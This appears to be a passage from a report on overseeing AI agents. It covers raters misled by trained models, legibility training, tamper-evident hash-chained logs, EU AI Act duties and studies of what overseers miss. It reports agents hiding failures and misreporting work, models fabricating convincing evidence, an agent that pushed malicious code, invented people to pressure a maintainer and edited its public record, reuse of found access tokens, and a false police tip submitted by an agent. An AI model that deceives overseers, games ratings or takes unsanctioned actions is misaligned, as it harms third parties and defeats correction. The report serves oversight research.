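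The 35 people who checked the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. The checkers earned more when they were right. The scores used in training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, not from the checkers. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

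Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed how people judged them.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Share of wrong human verdicts | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
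| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so random guesses would have been wrong half the time. After the agent was trained on the ratings of arguments, the checkers were wrong more often than that. They hadn't become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

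The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests the checkers wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled the checker, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

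The models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The study is still useful because nobody told the models to mislead anyone. The rewards were ordinary, imperfect measures of approval.

### Would it help to open the full log?

Letting the raters see everything does not necessarily solve these problems. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the checkers had the entire passage in front of them or could run the program themselves, yet they approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained.

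The time limit explains much of this. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the raters had three minutes. But an overseer with a long log and other work to do is normally short of time too. A rater who could open the log but doesn't will give the same rating as one who has no log.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Programs had to pass the complete set of tests, and answers to questions were checked against those that people had determined without a time limit. The models were correct more often after this training, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The objection therefore holds only if raters check everything they have access to.

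Extending the CUDA example gives an idea of how much checking would be enough. Suppose the rater opens the full record for some of the runs whose log doesn't mention CUDA and rates those runs correctly, and training uses the average of her ratings. With the numbers in the first table, a hidden failure scores −5 when she checks the full record and −2 when she doesn't, while an openly logged failure always scores −4. Hiding a failure would therefore score higher on average unless she checked at least two thirds of these runs.

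That is a lot of checking, but the amount needed depends heavily on the penalty. If r is 10 instead of 1, she needs to look in only about 26% of cases, even if her suspicion is as low as 10%. Occasional checks can work if the developer penalizes concealment heavily enough. They still require a log that contains the relevant facts, and this one doesn't record that the shop has changed accountants.

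### Agents that misreport their work

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examined whether agents hide bad news from users, as research on organisations has found employees do with their superiors. When something in the environment prevented an agent from doing its task, it sometimes hid the failure from the user or claimed to have performed operations that it hadn't.

This fits what Lang and colleagues' model predicts, but it doesn't prove that ratings were the cause. An agent could also make a false claim because it lost track of what it had done, which could also explain the reports that drifted towards an abandoned plan. To separate the explanations, a developer would have to train two copies of an agent, one on ratings of its reports and one on ratings of its logs, and compare how they report failures.

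The laboratories publish some figures of their own in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *GPT-5.2 "Thinking" Architecture* (2025), a blog post by AI Elite World, cites a deception rate of 1.6% in real use from the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In some of these cases, the model claimed to be working in the background when nothing was happening. A user who sees only the message can't distinguish this from real work, much like the rater who took silence to mean that NumPy was installed.

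According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the test reflects ordinary use, training does not inevitably produce misreporting, and evidence from older models can greatly overstate the problem in the newest ones. But 4.6% is about one summary in 22, so a developer who uses an agent all day could still receive a dishonest summary that day.

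A low rate in a test may also reflect what the model believes about the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. An agent that can work out what the grader sees can try directly to make that view look good, instead of learning how through trial and error. OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

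Another approach is to leave some views out of the scoring. Anthropic reported in its Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model therefore gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks good, which should make the reasoning more useful to a monitor.

Digital Applied reports a test from the Fable 5 card that gives some idea of how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. The monitor missed no sabotage when it could read the reasoning, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped writing it down.

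Developers can't easily do the same with the self-report. It is part of what the user receives, so it influences her rating even if nobody asks her about it.

### Training for a weaker checker

If a report has to count towards the score, developers can try to make bad work harder to disguise. Some researchers help the judge, for example by having two models debate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead changed the model whose work the judge checks.

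OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that when a model was trained only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems, its solutions became long and hard to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on those from a less trained one.

Their remedy uses a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. It alternates between two steps:

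1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one, however persuasive (soundness). In terms of the previous section, soundness means a bad solution can't produce the same display as a good one.

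The results also held for people, who judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

When the verifier had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to check.

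This training also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed, people seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge with each round.

Kirchner and colleagues' method made answers easier to check but improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall they call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracy as 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone.

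Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easy to check without losing accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to find the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, the solver's accuracy was 57.0% and the translated solutions' was 56.9%. A single model trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached 22.3%.

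This nearly removes the loss in accuracy, but the benefit is uncertain because Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their single model couldn't reason before it wrote its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

Neither study involved agents, and both relied on problems with known answers. An action log could partly substitute for known answers because it records what the agent did, but it can't show whether the owner would have wanted it.

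The translator has a more specific weakness as a model for agent reports. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps in between are completely different. This is fine in mathematics, where a proof can be valid no matter how anyone found it, but the shop owner needs to know what steps the agent took. A translator judged only on the final result could turn the invoice log into a clear and convincing account in which the agent compared every duplicate before deleting it, even if it hadn't.

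A translator for agents would therefore need a stricter rule. For example, every claim in the report might have to match an entry in the log, and every risky entry might have to appear in the report. Training on that rule requires a program that can reliably match claims to entries. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model for this, the model found support for 67% of the claims in a sample, while a human coder found support for 36%. An agent trained against such a lenient checker would have an incentive to make claims that the checker accepts but a human would not.

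## The full log beneath the simplified views

Tying every claim in a report to a log entry works only if the log is complete and the agent didn't write it. This matters even more when a product offers several tiers, or levels of detail for different readers. Suppose the invoice agent tells the shop owner that it removed duplicates and tells her bookkeeper that it removed a folder. If the agent wrote both accounts, another message from it can't settle which is right, but anyone can check them against the entry for operation 7 if software generates both from one log.

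Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relied on this difference in authorship when they checked agents' plans and reports against the log. Of the 20,641 claims they extracted from agents' reports, 1,075 (about 5%) were denials of an action, such as "I did not modify the config". They counted a denial as supported when no logged action touched the file in question. This method depends on a complete log, because otherwise a missing entry could mean that the agent left the file alone or that the software failed to record the change.

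The owner can benefit from the log without reading it herself. Her bookkeeper, the product's support staff or a program can compare her one-sentence view with the entries, as long as the entries exist.

### What an entry has to hold

The invoice log records the tool, arguments, target, result and time of each operation. That is enough to work out most of what happened, but not who was responsible or whether anyone agreed to it. Suppose the software had asked the owner for permission before the agent emailed the link. A fuller entry for operation 11 might then look like this:

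| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated by | Shop owner: "Please tidy up my invoices" | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent 3.2, run 88, no subagent | Which other runs may have the same fault? |
| Tool | send_email | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | Link to /Invoices, full text of the message | What left the shop? |
| Target | accounts@ledgerhouse.example | Who received it? |
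| Result | Accepted by the mail server | Did it work? |
| Time | 10:04:49 | What came before and after? |
| Approval | Owner pressed "Allow" at 10:04:47 | Did anyone agree? |
| Shown to the approver | "Share your invoices with your accountant?" | What did she agree to? |

The last field lets an investigator see that the owner's screen showed neither the address nor the kind of link. Without it, the log would make it look as though the owner had knowingly sent an open link to an old address. The Bybit executives' approvals were also genuine, but their screens misdescribed the transfer. The software should save the words as they appeared on the screen, because a developer may have changed the template by the time anyone investigates.

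The other fields also need more detail than they usually get. An entry for a command with a wildcard needs the list of files that matched, and an entry for a changed setting needs the old value. The invoice log records the folder's old sharing setting ("changed from owner only"), so somebody could change it back. It records only the number of files deleted, so an engineer with a backup would still have to work out which 66 files to restore.

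*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting much of the information about responsibility in an "agent card". The card could describe the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent. An identifier attached to the agent's requests would link its actions to the card. If the invoice agent's email carried this identifier, the mail provider could tell that an agent had sent it, and an investigator could find out whose agent it was.

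### Three linked entries

A log is also useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or remove old ones. The storage system enforces this rule, so an administrator or intruder with enough control over that system can switch it off. A hash chain can reveal changes to the log, although it can't prevent them.

In a hash chain, the software gives each entry a hash, a short code that changes when the text does. It calculates each hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

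A toy hash function can illustrate this with operations 7, 8 and 9 of the invoice log. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the number in the operation's result, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Operation | Result | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66 files deleted | 0 × 31 + 66 = 66 | 066 |
| 8 | 148 rows | 66 × 31 + 148 = 2,194 | 194 |
| 9 | 2 messages | 194 × 31 + 2 = 6,016 | 016 |

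Now suppose somebody changes "66 files deleted" to "39 files deleted", so that the deletion matches the 39 possible duplicates. An auditor recalculates the codes from the top:

1. Operation 7 now produces 039, but the stored code is 066, so the auditor notices the change.
2. If the forger has replaced that code too, operation 8 produces 357 instead of the stored 194.
3. If the forger has recalculated all three codes, the chain ends in 069 and contains no contradiction.
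4. If somebody outside the system received the code 016 when the run ended, the auditor can compare it with 069 and will still notice the change.

The outside copy is therefore needed to detect tampering by anyone who can rewrite the whole log. It also reveals when entries have been removed from the end. Removing operation 8 would break the chain, because the code for operation 9 would then be 048 instead of 016, but removing operation 9 leaves two entries with valid codes. Only someone who knows that the chain should end in 016, or that it should have three entries, can tell that one is missing.

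The toy function is easy to defeat, since a deletion of 1,066 files would also produce 066. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which it is infeasible to find a second text with the same code. Even then, the chain shows only that the entry has changed, so the auditor needs a copy of the original entry to recover the number.

If the software sends a code to an outside party once an hour, anyone who controls the log has up to an hour to rewrite new entries without contradicting a code already sent. The agent could do this too. Claude Code, for example, stores its session logs on the user's computer, where it may have permission to edit files.

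### What a valid chain cannot show

A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. If an agent writes a small script and runs it, the log may contain a single entry, "ran cleanup.py", for hundreds of deletions. The chain would still be valid even though the log is missing the individual deletions.

A second record can fill some of these gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that both the company that runs an agent and the provider of each tool can keep logs. An online storage service could record every deletion, whether it came from a script or a mouse click. Neither company could alter the other's log, so an auditor could compare the two. But each provider can log only the requests it receives, so the storage service's log wouldn't show why the agent deleted the files.

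A true entry can also mislead. A hash chain would prove that nobody had edited the accountant's address in the log, but not that the address still belonged to the right accountant.

Chan and colleagues note that people can download a model and run it on their own hardware, outside any company's service, so there may be no company able to keep a log. A malicious user might do this to avoid being logged.

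### Common formats for agent logs

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to automatically record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes agents easier to inspect than human employees. But a log's contents depend heavily on the product. Shared formats would let an auditor read logs from different companies with the same tools.

The nearest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity to monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI describe an agent's run as a tree of "spans", or timed operations. One span covers the whole run, and the spans beneath it cover each model call and tool use. The conventions also standardise the names of details such as the agent's identity and the tool's name.

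In late 2025, however, the conventions made a tool's arguments and results optional because they can contain sensitive data. They also had no standard field for an overseer's approval or for what the overseer saw. A product could follow the conventions and record that an agent used "delete" without recording which folder it deleted. These gaps are understandable because engineers mostly use such records to find slow or failing operations, but the shop owner would need the missing information in a dispute.

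The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been drafting a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for AI systems in general, not just agents.

Chan and colleagues describe options ranging from occasional samples or high-level summaries to a full record of everything an agent does, with the fullest logs for the riskiest uses. Varying the detail this way would keep costs down, but a log of summaries is itself a simplified view, and nobody can use it to find an action missing from another summary if the log leaves out that action too.

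### An edited history and an unread log

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show what a separate record makes possible and how little it helps while nobody reads it. The first happened during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The exercise ran with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but a human reviewer rejected it.

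When somebody publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless". AISI describes the editing only in that sentence and doesn't explain how the agent did it. The context suggests that the agent edited its public activity on GitHub, and AISI doesn't report any change to its own logs.

This is a good argument for keeping a record that the agent can't reach. The edited activity could have looked harmless to someone who checked it later, but AISI still had the transcripts of its runs. It searched them with automated tools and expert reviewers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

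The logs also had to be read together. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. In the log of a single run, signing in to an existing account might look unremarkable.

The conditions were unusual, and AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test. But the delay in noticing is relevant to any agent. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise.

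Anthropic took much longer to notice a false police tip. The company disclosed it in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The report covers cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, or got around limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

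On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

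Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police said they heard about it on 7 October, but Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the submission in their own records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

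The tip had been in Anthropic's test logs since July, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company began reviewing old transcripts that month, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left the tests it considered less risky for last. Novaknown also relays press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had promptly read the May record, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

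Reading everything is a huge job, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review.

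Those 9.2 million are less than 2% of the total, but a person who spent one minute on each would need about 90 working years, so people can't routinely read a log of this size. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the police tip 19 days later. It regards the tip as less serious than the break-ins, so the two findings are consistent, but a search for one kind of problem is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

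### Logs and overseers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the logs and human overseers of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in recruitment. An agent that tidies invoices would not normally fall into this category. Chan and colleagues describe a hiring agent that would be high-risk because it screens job applications, interviews people and makes the final hiring decision.

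The Act distinguishes the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively. They can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design also helps them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. |
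| 19 | Provider | The provider keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. |
| 26 | Deployer | The deployer gives oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception. |

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

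A self-report could hardly satisfy the Act's logging duties, because Article 12 requires events to be recorded automatically and a self-report is the agent's own account of them. But the Act doesn't explicitly require a complete action log. A provider could argue that a filtered log contains all the relevant events, though whether it does depends on the filter. If the filter removes every record of the hiring agent reading a file, nobody can find out later whether the agent opened the applications before rejecting them.

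The duties on oversight are different, and a simplified view could well be the best way to satisfy them. A personnel manager who receives 10,000 raw log entries can't realistically notice an anomaly. A page showing "Rejected 40 applicants, 12 without opening their applications" would make one obvious. If the page showed only "Rejected 40 applicants", the manager couldn't tell whether the agent had read the applications, however well trained she was. That view would be inadequate on the most natural reading of Article 14. No court has tested this reading, and the Act leaves room for argument because overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

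Even with a good view, the deployer would still have its own duty under Article 26 to ensure that the manager has the competence to judge what she sees and the authority to stop the agent.

The six-month minimum may also be too short. Chan and colleagues cite the hiring agent as an example of slow-emerging harm, since its bias may become visible only after many decisions. They conclude that some logs may have to be kept well after the agent stops operating.

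The Act does least for the people this report is mainly concerned with, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A pensioner whose agent manages her email therefore has no duty to keep logs or become competent. That is reasonable, but nobody else has a duty under Article 26 to oversee the agent for her.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. The median session in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 59 actions. If each log entry took two kilobytes of text, 20 such sessions a day would produce less than a gigabyte a year. Adding a half-megabyte screenshot to every entry would raise that to about 215 gigabytes. Text logs are therefore cheap for a small business to store, unless they include a copy of every document the agent reads. For a company with millions of users, storing even the text is a significant expense.

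Privacy is a harder problem because a full log contains information about people who never agreed to use the agent. The invoice log would include customers' names, suppliers' prices and parts of the accountant's emails. Chan and colleagues point out that data protection law may treat such logs as personal data. They also warn that companies and governments could use the records for surveillance if agents do much of what people now do themselves.

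Some companies already sell language models with a promise not to log what customers send. Chan and colleagues note that these services can still check for abuse as it happens, because a program can examine an action without storing it. This protects privacy, but it leaves no log to check a report against later.

One suggestion is to limit access to the minimum that each reader needs. A regulator might receive only statistics, a researcher might see records without names, and an investigator might have to justify a request for a particular person's log. These limits also simplify the record for everyone without full access, but the complete version still exists if a dispute arises.

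A developer can make personal data deletable without breaking the log's hash chain by keeping the data in a separate file and putting only its hash in the chain. If a customer's name were in the chain itself, removing it would look like tampering. The hash should also cover a long random number that is stored with the data and deleted with it. Otherwise, somebody could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

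The full log can also expose passwords and access tokens (codes that give a program entry to an account). An agent may put one in a tool's arguments, and software that logs every argument will save it in plain text. Thieves, and possibly other agents, then have a reason to target the log. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude Mythos 5 came across valid tokens in the configuration of a local authority's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly.

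The software should replace each secret with a label, such as "mail password 2", before it writes the log entry. An investigator needs to know which password the agent used, but almost never needs the password itself. Automatic removal can miss a secret in an unexpected place, such as a password in the middle of an email, so the full log still needs stricter protection than the views made from it.

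## What overseers of different skill notice

A complete and well-protected log can settle a dispute about what an agent did, but somebody first has to suspect that something went wrong. In experiments, people who review an agent's work miss many of its errors, sometimes even when the evidence is on their screen. How many they miss depends partly on the display and on what they already know.

### Three kinds of expertise

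An overseer can be an expert in the task's subject, in computing or in agents, and each can notice something different in the invoice log. A bookkeeper, who knows the subject, would doubt that the agent's duplicates were really duplicates. A system administrator would recognise "recursive, bypass trash" as a permanent deletion. Someone who has worked with agents for a year knows that they tend to overstate what they have established, and might compare the 39 possible duplicates with the 66 files the agent deleted.

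The shop owner may have none of this training, but she has subject knowledge that outside experts lack, such as whether she has changed accountants.

One person often has several kinds of expertise, so it is hard to tell which kind helped. A programmer who reviews an agent's code has at least two, because computing is the subject of the task.

### Small errors in a readable trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with twelve participants, in which they varied the display. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so the studies provide little evidence about differences in skill.

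In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI with its ordinary trace and ran three tasks at once, none of which needed special training. The tasks were to put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve.

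The aquarium errors were small, but they changed the answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

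Most participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Several looked at the result first and opened the trace only if something in the result seemed unlikely. This is a sensible shortcut, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, because the saving calculated from it looks believable.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished runs. The Flowchart had boxes for the agent's main actions and arrows between them. The Citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The Specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the agent's assumptions (for example, that the family would bring no guests).

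| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so the Specification may have had easier ones. Readers of the Specification spent the most time and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display, so some of its advantage may come from more reading.

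### Why a reasonable process is convincing

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

However, an agent can choose the right steps and still make a mistake in one of them. For the aquarium task, the right method is to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the child's price on the website or made it up, so a reader who approves the flowchart has checked the method but not whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

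Supporting evidence misled people in a similar way. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have used themselves. Others didn't open every screenshot behind a claim, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

Looking at the process did help when the agent had skipped a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a particular review to see whether the reviewer had a child. People also felt lost when they saw only the checklist, without the order of events. Overseers can therefore find missing steps fairly well by comparing the agent's method with their own, but this works poorly for steps done badly. The comparison also requires subject expertise, even if only an everyday idea of how the task should be done.

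In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and the assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
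| Average time when the person found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after finding an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 with the original trace. The new interface helped them find errors faster, but the published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The gain came entirely from the right answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the original trace.

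The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the new interface, people who missed an error were surer of their verdict than people who found one. There were only 11 missed errors with each interface, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. But the checklist is a plausible cause. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and the researchers also ticked requirements that the agent's trace wrongly described as met. A product that builds its checklist from the agent's own account would show the same false ticks.

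Better displays help people look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that divides a long run into separate views, such as a timeline and a list of output files. Eight participants answered factual questions about two research runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also reported less mental effort with AgentGUI.

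Participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the quiz even indicated where to look. Such an interface would probably help an overseer who suspects that her agent deleted something. An overseer who suspects nothing would have to work out what might be wrong, as the Microsoft participants did. Zhao and colleagues describe their sample as small and rather homogeneous, and they didn't compare people of different skill.

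### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people of different skill. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python programming, and each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

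Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result.

| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The groups at either end are very small. Each person faced two silent defects, so the beginners' 17% is about 2 out of 12, and one more success would have raised it to 25%. The trend is believable, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The task mattered at least as much as expertise, since people resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

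Experience with agents made no detectable difference. People who often gave an AI several steps of work at a time were no more thorough than the others and found no more defects. The study had 36 participants, so such experience may still help, but the result gives a company little reason to treat its heaviest users of agents as its best overseers. The study can't separate subject expertise from computing expertise, because the task was programming.

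In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 of those 65 the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task shows why generic checking fails. The agent's code had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal the error, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it either, though it looks sensible. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

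In five of the 35 cases where people produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they didn't realise what it meant. A fuller log can supply evidence, but the reader still has to know which evidence matters and recognise a bad result.

People who missed a defect were usually confident. Of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect, and it barely changed after they saw their results from the first three tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues add that the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An employer therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

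People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they caught the defect. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it.

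People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for overseeing good agents, because they succeed many times between failures.

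### Watching the agent work

Overseers may catch errors more easily while an agent is working than after it finishes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent that stops whenever it changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can question or correct the step before the agent continues. Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an equally capable ordinary agent. The researchers report that people caught errors with PISTA that they would have missed in a review afterwards.

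Stopping at each step doesn't tell people what to question, though. Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues tested a simpler version with eight people, most of whom used spreadsheets every day. They could see which cells had changed, but half complained that the logic behind the values was hidden. Participants were often unsure what to examine, and all wanted a "second pair of eyes".

Watching an agent that doesn't stop at every step can even narrow what people notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied dark patterns, which are web designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. They recruited 22 adults, nearly all with a university degree, through social media and word of mouth. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing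 agent. They could skip the rest of a recording if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

People did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 patterns and worse on two. The other four fooled nobody in either role. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people.

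Supervisors reported noticing less manipulation than when they worked alone, so the gains from supervision may not come from spotting it better. They said they had seen nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trap they had never identified. The two largest gains were also on patterns where Operator had paused to ask for confirmation in an earlier test without a supervisor.

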